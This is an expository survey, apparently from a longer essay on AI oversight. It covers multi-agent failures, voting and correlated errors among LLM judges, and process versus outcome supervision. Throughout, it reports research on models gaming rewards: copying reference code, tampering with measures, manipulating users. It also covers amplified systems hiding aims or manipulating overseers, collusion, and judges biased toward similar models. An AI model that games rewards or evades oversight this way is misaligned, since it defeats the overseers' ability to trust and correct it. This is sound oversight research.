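In 2025, Cemri and colleagues collected records of more than 1,600 runs by teams of AI agents. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), they sorted the failures into 14 kinds, which fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same categories to its own agents and reports a prevalence of 11.8% for ignoring explicit instructions and 6.8% for continuing despite an unclear task. Agents that make either mistake are answering a different question from the one they received.

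Combining agents' answers can go wrong even when one agent has seen the right answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents that estimated probabilities. In one case, agents criticised each other's estimates until the group dropped a correct minority view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and later agents gave a confident estimate without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence.

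Better models may not be enough to fix this. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues as concluding that a flawed structure can cause even an organisation of sophisticated members to fail. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), describing an earlier version of Cemri and colleagues' study, reports that clearer roles and better coordination didn't solve the problem either. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) warns that developers could make an unreliable system look trustworthy by adding superficial monitoring. Its data include only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so they can't show how often teams fail or which of these problems successful teams also have.

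A human overseer would have to coordinate assistants stronger than themselves. Kim and colleagues tested whether weak coordinators can use stronger assistants by mixing strong and weak models on a web-browsing task. For all three companies' models, teams with a weak coordinator and strong assistants did better than teams with a strong coordinator and weak assistants. This is encouraging, but coordinated teams of mixed strength still scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the strong model.

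### Keeping errors from building up

If a task has s steps, each independently correct with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, then the chance of success is pˢ. With 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step task succeeds only about 37% of the time.

EleutherAI, an open research group, saw accuracy fall like this in early tests with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The model had to evaluate arithmetic expressions with nested brackets. The examples in its prompt showed every intermediate step in one version and only the answers in the other.

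| Depth of nesting | Correct when working in steps | Correct when answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% |

Working in steps helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell quickly with depth. Deeper problems had more steps, and GPT-3 also got a larger share of the individual steps wrong, rising from 34% at the first depth to 80% at the third. On word problems, where the worked examples often left out how to get from one step to the next, it scored about 22%, barely better than guessing among five options.

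Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that errors don't have to build up. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Other researchers had found that leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but failed completely with more.

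Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the chance of getting every move right would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵. The researchers therefore asked the model for each move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. They also threw out answers that were very long or badly formatted, because the reasoning behind them was often confused. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

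The voting worked partly because the pieces were small. A model that gets each move right 90% of the time will get ten moves in a row right 35% of the time, but a hundred in a row only about 0.003% of the time. If each call had to produce a hundred moves, correct answers would be so rare that votes would hardly ever agree. The computation needed for reliable voting therefore grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

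The mistakes also had to differ from one attempt to the next. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sample moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, though, some moves were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues note that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can ruin a long task.

This is strong evidence that a system can keep errors under control when someone else has already split the problem into steps. Every prompt contained a strategy that solves the puzzle, the researchers had decided what counted as a step, and combining the answers meant only putting the moves in order. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short computer program can also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether a system can carry out a plan, separately from whether it has the insight to make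 one. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, some agents proposed ways to split the problem and others voted on the proposals. The researchers call the results promising, but a model could have learned well-known multiplication methods in training. They leave open whether some important problems have no usable split, or have one that no one could find with a feasible amount of computation.

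Isolating each step also makes earlier mistakes harder to catch. *LEAD* (2026), which tests this approach on the Towers of Hanoi and a similar puzzle, explains that hiding earlier work keeps past mistakes from disrupting the model's reasoning. But a component that sees only the current position can't detect those mistakes.

When agents do share their work, they can spread mistakes. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in one agent's instructions and tracked how many others adopted it. In teams that passed work along a chain, the error spread one agent at a time. When several agents repeated the error to the same agent, their messages reinforced each other, and the receiving agent could not tell that they all came from the same source.

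Kim and colleagues report an error growth factor of 17.2 for teams whose agents worked separately, and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator that checked their work. These factors estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not the increase in wrong answers. On their other measure, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. After they accounted for other differences between the teams, error growth did not significantly predict success. The comparison also shows little about voting, because the system joined the separate agents' answers together instead of having the agents vote.

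### Does good conduct carry over?

Even a system that always finds correct answers could use them for a bad purpose. Yudkowsky's main objection was that a system made of well-intentioned parts may not have good intentions itself. He compared it to John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules for manipulating symbols. If the room as a whole can understand something that the person inside doesn't, it can also want something that the person doesn't. Kind and honest people could run a harmful computer program by hand, one symbol at a time, and their kindness wouldn't help because none of them would know what the program was doing.

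Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but said his argument didn't assume they do. In his view, a system comes to pursue bad goals because something in it selects for them, as when training rewards whatever wins approval. His plan was to start with weak agents that had no such process, combine them in a way that added none, and repeat. When a commenter accused him of claiming to have removed all pressure towards bad behaviour, he replied that removing it was the goal. He listed several ways the pressure might return, including competition between ideas as they spread through the system.

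This makes the fifth premise narrower and easier to defend, but it requires someone to recognise a dangerous process when one appears. Yudkowsky expected that a system built to seek its members' approval would find ways to manipulate them if it was much cleverer than they were. Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents could carry out harmful optimisation unintentionally, and that amplification would work only if it could add ability without causing it. He thought their remaining disagreement was about how far people can decompose thinking, and hoped that experiments on simple tasks would resolve it.

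Yudkowsky also argued that nothing outside the system can correct it. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, could improve through repeated search and training because the rules of Go determine who wins. An amplified person has only their own judgement to go by. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he believed people would eventually reach good enough answers.

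Copying the system into a single model adds a further risk. Yudkowsky's example was a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and also secretly sends mobile-phone signals. A test can easily confirm that it solves the cube, but not that it does nothing else. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, but Yudkowsky and Christiano both doubted that it was practical. Christiano instead proposed that a stronger overseer look inside the weaker model for hidden aims, and that researchers find the situations in which the model was most likely to do harm. He called both problems hard.

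Meyerson and colleagues suggest that splitting tasks into very small pieces could make AI systems safer, because an agent with one narrow job is easier to confine and audit, and separate agents have fewer chances to collude. Their experiment didn't test this, since nobody gave the agents a reason to misbehave. The other decomposition experiments described here also didn't test whether good conduct carries over to the combined system. A narrow job would limit the harm one agent could do on its own, but also what it could notice. An agent that sees only a position and a strategy will make the next move whether the strategy's purpose is good or bad.

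## Adding more checkers and taking a vote

The model in the Towers of Hanoi experiment got through a million moves because several calls voted on each one. The mathematics of such votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician who published a theorem about juries in 1785. Suppose that n jurors, an odd number, choose between two answers and the majority decides. If each juror is right with probability p, the probability that the majority is right is

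Pₙ = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

where k is the number of jurors who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick them. For three jurors this comes to p³ + 3p²(1 − p). Jurors who are each right 70% of the time reach 78% as a jury of three and 97% as a jury of 21.

The formula assumes that jurors are independent, meaning that whether one is right gives no information about whether the others are. The theorem also requires competence, meaning that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong. If both conditions hold and the jurors are equally competent, larger juries are more reliable, and their reliability approaches 100% as they grow, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021). Voting makes things worse when each juror is more likely to be wrong than right. If each is right 30% of the time, the majority of a jury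 of 21 is right only 3% of the time.

After a vote, the winning margin matters more than the number of advisers. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 AI advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split 8 to 6. Under the theorem's conditions, an answer that leads by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ), where p is each adviser's accuracy, however many advisers voted. So an 8–6 split is no better evidence than two votes to none. This is a reason to keep collecting votes until one answer leads by three, as Meyerson and colleagues did, instead of collecting a fixed number.

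### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

John von Neumann (1956), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked out how to build voting into a machine. He first presented the work in lectures in 1952, when computers ran on thousands of vacuum tubes that sometimes failed. His simplest design runs three copies of a circuit and feeds their outputs into a voting part, which passes on whatever at least two of them agree on. The voting part can also fail, with probability ε. If each copy is independently wrong with probability η, the final output is wrong with probability

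η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

With η at 5% and ε at 1%, the error rate falls from 5% to about 1.7%. It can't fall below 1%, because the whole machine can be no more reliable than its last part. If ε is one sixth or more, repeating the procedure eventually makes the output no better than a coin toss. An amplified overseer is also limited by its last part. A program can count votes almost perfectly, but if a reviewer reads twenty findings and then gives a verdict, the reviewer's own mistakes limit the verdict's reliability.

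Using this design at every stage of a long calculation is impractical, since each stage triples the number of parts. Von Neumann calculated that 160 stages would require about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many parts, somewhat more than the estimated number of electrons in the universe. He therefore proposed a second design, called multiplexing, which replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and "no" if at most 7% do.

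Every operation on the bundles leaves some wires wrong, so a restoring stage follows. The simplest version takes a majority vote within groups of three wires. If 20% of the wires were wrong before, about 10% are wrong afterwards. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in fewer than one in a billion. But if the parts fail more than about 1% of the time, larger bundles cannot make the risk arbitrarily small. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, which he considered impractical with the technology of the time.

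The restoring stage works only if the wrong wires are spread randomly through the bundle. Wires that branch from the same part are all right or all wrong together, so three of them in one group would count as a single vote. Von Neumann solved this by shuffling the wires before each vote. He warned that without shuffling, a machine could retain its errors and keep repeating them.

Shuffling can't help if every part has the same weakness. Von Neumann assumed that each part fails with a fixed probability, whatever its inputs or history, and admitted that this was unrealistic. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that hardware parts may wear out independently, but that this doesn't mean design faults are independent. Even hardware parts can fail together, as when cold weather stiffened both the main and the backup seal in a booster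 of the space shuttle Challenger.

### One shared error in ten

The 100-step task described earlier succeeds only about 37% of the time if one checker handles each step with 99% accuracy. With three independent checkers and a majority vote, a step fails only when at least two of them are wrong, which happens with probability 3(0.01)² − 2(0.01)³, or about 0.0003. The task then succeeds about 97% of the time. Much of this benefit can be lost if the checkers share even a small fraction of their errors.

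If all three checkers share one tenth of their errors, they all make the same mistake on one step in a thousand. This is a common-cause error, a mistake that several components make together because they share a weakness. Each checker also makes separate mistakes on about nine steps in a thousand. Voting removes nearly all the separate mistakes but none of the shared ones, so the task succeeds only about 88% of the time.

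| Checkers per step | Success if all errors are independent | Success if one tenth of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 3 | 97% | 88% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 90.4% |
| No limit | 100% | 90.5% |

The correlation ρ is a common measure of shared error. It is 0 when errors are independent, 1 when judges always err together, and about 0.1 in this example. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for AI agents, gives n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) as the number of independent judges equivalent to a panel of n. At a correlation of 0.1, twenty assistants are equivalent to about seven independent ones, and no panel is equivalent to more than ten. The survey also proves that adding judges can't by itself guarantee an error rate below ρ times that of a single judge. Here that limit is 0.1 × 1%, or one step in a thousand, which is the rate of shared errors.

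Judges can share errors without communicating. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, learned similar ways of reasoning and perhaps sat in the same hot room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an attempt to save the jury theorem by considering only cases with the same common causes, since the jurors' remaining errors may then be independent. But if the evidence they share is misleading, most jurors will be wrong. So the more common causes we hold fixed to get independence, the harder it is to claim that jurors are always competent.

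Suppose the evidence points the right way in 90% of trials, where each juror is right 80% of the time, and misleads in the other 10%, where each juror is right only 20% of the time. A juror is then right in 74% of trials overall, so Condorcet's formula gives a jury of 21 a 99% chance of being right. Its actual chance is about 90%, and a larger jury can't do better. When the evidence misleads, a single juror is wrong 80% of the time, but the jury of 21 is wrong 99.9% of the time.

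### Programs and loans that failed together

Software engineers hoped that programmers working separately would make independent errors. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, and a vote among the versions determines the output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether the versions fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work and accepted a program only after it passed 200 tests. They ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

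The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own rate, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255 inputs, and on two of these, eight programs failed at once. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

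Programs from both universities failed together, so similar training at one university doesn't explain the result. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically valid but can go wrong with a computer's limited precision. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. If so, careful testing reduces the number of errors but raises the share that voting can't remove.

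Voting would still have helped. The average program failed on about 702 inputs in a million. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that in an average group of three, two or more programs would have failed together on about 37. That is 19 times better than one program, but if the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about one. The experiment used versions of a single, fairly short program, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

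Testing can't establish whether programs fail independently in the systems that most need to be reliable. Showing with 95% confidence that two programs fail together less than once in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such levels of reliability and that the other arguments for it are too weak.

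Finance relied on a similar premise before the 2008 crisis. Banks pooled risky loans and sold ranked claims on the pool. The lowest-ranked claims took the first losses, so the top ones lost money only if many borrowers defaulted. Coval, Jurek and Stafford explain in *The Economics of Structured Finance* that this made many of the claims far safer than the average loan in the pool, and that investors saw most of them as virtually risk-free.

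Correlation between defaults can make large losses much more likely. Suppose a pool contains 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top claim loses money only if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, the top claim has about a one in 50 million chance of losing money. Now suppose there is a 5% chance of a recession, and each loan has a 30% chance of default in a recession and a 3.7% chance otherwise. Each loan still has about a 5% chance of default overall, but the top claim now loses money about one time in 20.

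Coval and colleagues found that most of these securities could have earned high ratings only if the rating agencies were extraordinarily confident in their estimates of default risk and correlation. Dividing a pool into ranked claims also magnified any errors in those estimates. *Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) presents anecdotal evidence that overreliance on models that did not account for economy-wide causes of default was a main cause of the ratings disaster. Issuers used these models to build many similar securities, so any mistake in a model affected all of them. More than 80% of the securities had passed checks by two or three rating agencies.

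Pooling removed the risk of scattered defaults but not the risk of many defaults at once. Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008) compared many of these products to bonds that default only in severe economic conditions. A large panel of checkers has a similar weakness. The errors that remain after a vote are mostly ones that many checkers make together, so the overseer may see little dissent to warn it.

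### Shared mistakes among language models

N-version programming was always expensive, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new experiments with it, prompted by how cheaply language models write code. Language models also make it cheap to add checkers, but many models learned from similar text and have similar designs, so they may be less independent than Knight and Leveson's students.

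*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses results from two sets of multiple-choice tests to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Source of results | Number of models | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

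The comparison with random answers may exaggerate how alike the models are, since some wrong answers are tempting to almost anyone. But the reason the models choose the same wrong answer hardly matters for voting, because that answer wins the vote either way.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13 percentage points more often than two average models, while coming from the same company added only 2 points. On HuggingFace, higher accuracy added about 5 points and coming from the same company about 7. Kim, Garg and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions. With human ratings as the standard, the more accurate models again had more strongly correlated errors.

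Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They calculated how often two models agree (c_obs) and how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree (c_exp). Their score is (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp), so independent models score 0 and identical, fully confident ones score 1. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more similar among more accurate models, and harder questions didn't seem to explain the trend.

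These two studies are good evidence that shared mistakes rise with capability, though most of that evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and all of it from models that newer ones have overtaken. Other studies estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examine panels of AI judges, while *SynthAVE* (2026) uses a panel to check product descriptions for online shops. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests small models on rough numerical estimates.

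| Study | Votes or estimates | Average correlation of errors | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 30 | 0.59 | 1.65 |

If the errors in the 100-step task had a correlation of 0.4, even an unlimited number of checkers would raise its success rate only to about 67%.

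An average correlation can still understate the risk that every judge is wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions and found that all of them were wrong on 3.3%. A standard structured-credit model, given the average correlation between pairs of language models, predicted 0.11%. The gap remained when the panel had only one model from each company. Bad questions or wrong answer keys could account for some of these failures, but the nine-judge study found the same pattern, with all nine judges wrong on 51 items when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

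Correlation also depends on the task, so two models that err independently on one kind of work may not do so on another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, with 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used 62 other tasks, reports an average correlation of 0.90 among a group of other models but only 0.12 between a Claude model and a Gemini model.

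### What a more diverse panel can repair

Asking one model the same question many times and combining the answers removes only the errors that vary between attempts. This worked for most moves in the Towers of Hanoi. In the numerical estimates, a model's repeated answers to each question varied independently around an average that was often wrong, so thirty answers from one model were typically little more useful than one.

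Using different models can help with errors of this second kind. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, and the panel did better than any single judge. Still, at a correlation of 0.34, no number of judges provides more evidence than three independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that varying the judges' family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate shared errors.

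Adding different models can hurt if they are weaker judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

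Better ways of combining votes can recover some of the loss. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that majority voting can fall short of the best possible rule when judges' errors depend on one another. For example, if two judges nearly always agree, a better rule might count their votes as little more than one. Such a rule requires an estimate of the dependence, and *Bridging Dependence* (2026) argues that safety claims based on voting need a measure of it too. Developers can also discard suspect votes. Meyerson and colleagues compared repairing badly formatted answers with discarding them, and found that discarding them helped mainly by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

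The judges also need to differ from the system they are judging. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. A large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67% correct, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions they scored 41% and 51% respectively. Kim, Garg and colleagues explain that this can happen because a judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it correct when another model gives it. The judge also marks down right answers to questions it would have got wrong, so it underrates models better than itself.

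No mix of judges can make up for misleading evidence that they all share. If the safety report leaves out the failed experiments, twenty different models reading it may all be misled, and so may a jury listening to a debate about it. Rerunning the experiments would help more than adding a twenty-first reader, because it could produce evidence that the report doesn't contain.

A panel can also serve as an alarm. If two checkers give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, however strongly their errors are correlated. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its wing flaps and slats. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected and the crew relied on backup procedures. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when two programs disagreed. An overseer could similarly send disputed findings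 to a human expert or delay a model's release, but this would not catch mistakes that all the checkers agree on.

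## Rewarding each step instead of the final answer

Voting and disagreement alarms catch mistakes in work a model has already done. Process supervision aims to change how the model works by rewarding good steps during training. The alternative, outcome supervision, rewards only good results.

### The case for judging in advance

In 2022 Ought argued for process supervision with the example of an AI adviser that recommends trades, product launches and hires to a business. Under outcome supervision, developers train the adviser on business returns or some other long-term measure, so it learns to recommend what looks good in hindsight. Under process supervision, it learns to recommend what looks good in advance to a human supervisor, who has AI tools for examining each recommendation thoroughly.

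Judging in foresight has an advantage when results arrive late or never. If a product takes five years to pay off, an adviser trained on returns gets no feedback on the launch until then, while a supervisor can assess the plan today. People already judge some work this way. Ought mentions the engineers who expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

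The other advantage is that the adviser has less reason to game the outcome measure. An adviser rewarded for reported returns might learn to push costs past the date of the report. Ought expects sufficiently capable systems to eventually exploit any flawed measure if that is easier than doing the job, even by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. If the reward depends only on the supervisor's view of each recommendation, inflating the returns later does not increase it.

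One reply is that people have little time for supervision and may do better to spend it specifying outcomes. Instead of spending ten hours rating individual recommendations, a company could spend them designing a measure of success that includes legal costs, staff turnover and lost customers, then use it to score any number of recommendations. This reply is strong when results arrive soon and are hard to fake. It is much weaker for a 30-year forecast, because a better measure doesn't make the results arrive any sooner.

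Ought also saw a practical threat to its proposal. Developers can almost always improve a system on any one measure by training all its parts together for that measure, but the parts then lose their separate roles and nobody can check them one at a time. Ought suggested that a process-based system might protect itself by having one part reject changes that blur the roles of the others. A commenter on Ought's post asked why the people running such a system would include that rule when they were under strong pressure to improve results. Another comment suggested they might do so because a system trained only on results may misbehave in unfamiliar conditions.

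### How a reward model judges steps

People can't rate every step a model takes in training, so developers train a reward model to predict human ratings. An outcome reward model learns from labels on complete solutions, which usually record only whether the final answer was right. A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps.

The difference matters when a solution reaches the right answer through a wrong step. Suppose a model has to simplify the fraction 16/64 and writes:

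1. Both numbers contain the digit 6.
2. Crossing out the 6s leaves 1/4.
3. The answer is 1/4.

The answer is correct, but step 2 isn't valid. The same trick turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the right answer is 1/3. An outcome label marks the whole solution as correct, so training on it encourages the trick, while a process label marks step 2 as wrong.

To train a process reward model, people read many solutions and label each step. The model learns to predict each label from the problem and the steps so far. Given a new solution, it estimates the probability that each step is correct. A common overall score is the product of these probabilities. If the three steps above got 0.99, 0.05 and 0.90, the solution would score about 0.04. Multiplying penalises long solutions a little, since a solution with five steps at 0.98 each scores 0.90 and one with twenty such steps scores 0.67.

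Developers can use the score to choose the best of many solutions from a fixed model, or as a reward for training that model. Training requires a much more reliable judge, because the model may learn to do whatever the judge mistakenly approves.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of supervision on primary-school word problems. They trained one model to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. They gave another only five worked examples, then trained it on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. For each test problem, they generated 96 solutions and selected one, either by a vote on the final answer or with a reward model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained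 a reasoning mistake.

| What the model learned from | How the solution was selected | Wrong final answer | Faulty reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written steps | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written steps | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

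The two models gave almost equally accurate answers, but the one trained on final answers made reasoning errors much more often. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to find how many masks he uses in two days. It correctly worked out that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the right answer, 12.

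The figures for reasoning are rough because they come from only 200 solutions per model and raters often disagreed. With a vote, the model trained on human-written steps had an error rate of 4.8% if both raters had to find a mistake and 18.0% if one was enough. For the model trained on final answers, the corresponding rates were 7.9% and 31.7%.

The outcome reward model predicted well whether steps were correct, although it was trained only on final answers. Its predictions agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time and with the final-answer labels 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it was easier for the model to recognise a sound step than to calculate the answer itself. When they used reward models for training as well as selection, the two kinds performed about equally well, with faulty reasoning rates of 3.4% for the outcome model and 3.8% for the process model. They warned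 that this might not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps can help to get a good rating. For example, manipulating users may raise the satisfaction they report.

The study also gives some support to the reply about scarce supervision. A final answer took one to four tokens (words or parts of words) of human input per question, compared with hundreds for a written solution. When only the final answer needs to be right, outcome labels take much less human input.

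Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, made a similar comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. Most of these solutions had wrong answers but high scores from the latest version of the process reward model, so the labels corrected its mistakes. The researchers then generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process reward model's top choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time, more often than the outcome reward model's top choice or the majority vote. On 234 questions from recent exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model was right 72.9% of the time, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

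The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the comparison was unfair. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller models on identical sets of solutions, using the large process reward model instead of people to provide the labels. Step labels still worked better. The researchers attribute the contrast with the earlier study to the amount of feedback. In their own data, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and the advantage of step labels appeared as their number grew.

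In these experiments, the researchers used the reward model only to select solutions, never to train the model that wrote them. They scored the selections by their final answers, not their reasoning. Even so, the reward model accepted some wrong steps. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to have the same contents afterwards. The reward model accepted a solution that counted five favourable cases out of 30 and answered 1/6. But Bob's bag contains two balls of the colour Alice gave him, so there are ten favourable cases and the answer is 1/3.

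### Why DeepSeek gave up on step rewards

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could improve greatly at mathematics without being rewarded for each step. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a preliminary model, R1-Zero, which was rewarded only for correct results on mathematics, coding and logic problems and for using a set format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

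DeepSeek had also tried process reward models and explained why it abandoned them. General reasoning has no obvious unit that counts as a step, and it is difficult to decide whether an intermediate step is correct. Models may label steps poorly, and human labels are too expensive to collect on a large scale. A model trained against a learned judge also ends up gaming it, and retraining the judge takes more computation and complicates the work. DeepSeek found that step judges were good at ranking finished answers, but that their benefit in large-scale training was small compared with the extra computation. The company added that its failures didn't prove the method couldn't work.

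The concern about gaming applies to any learned judge, and DeepSeek avoided learned outcome judges for reasoning tasks too. It used fixed rules instead, such as comparing an answer with the known one or running code against tests, but models can game fixed rules as well. In *Kevin* (2025), researchers rewarded models for writing fast, correct programs for graphics chips. Early models often copied the reference program they were supposed to replace. A stronger model rewrote the simple operations and left the ones that took the most computation untouched, until the researchers gave zero reward to any answer that did this.

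Some researchers tried to get step labels without human labellers. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes one such method, Math-Shepherd, in which a model continues from a given step several times and the step is rated by how often the continuations reach the right answer. This costs less than human labelling, but like outcome labels, it can reward wrong steps that lead to the right answer. In the 16/64 example, every continuation of the wrong step could reach 1/4, so the step would get a high rating. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) also cites a finding that early process reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in the two standard collections, which Uesato and Lightman used.

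### How much can a learner infer from results?

Developers might still need step labels if learning from outcomes took vastly more data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that it doesn't, under certain assumptions. In their model, each of the H steps in a solution has a true reward, and the outcome is the sum

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H.

A learner who sees only R is like someone who sees only the totals on shopping receipts. One total doesn't reveal the price of bread, but a large and varied collection of receipts does. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the error in predicting a new model's average score from N solutions is at most proportional to

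H^(3/2) × √(C/N).

Here C measures how well the data cover the new model's behaviour. It is the largest ratio of how often the new model takes a step in some situation to how often the data include that step there. If the data never include a step that the new model takes, C is infinite and the guarantee is worthless.

The theorem still allows outcome supervision to need more data than process supervision. Under this bound, solutions with ten times as many steps could require up to 1,000 times as much data for the same accuracy. But the requirement grows as a power of the number of steps, whereas people had feared exponential growth. Jia and colleagues conclude that if outcome supervision does worse in practice, the algorithms are probably the cause.

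The result assumes that a step is good exactly to the extent that it adds to the outcome. If a wrong step leads to the right answer, or if an adviser can inflate the reported returns, the total no longer reflects what people want from the steps. Training the learner on more totals then makes it better at predicting the flawed measure.

### Checking proofs, and checking the checks

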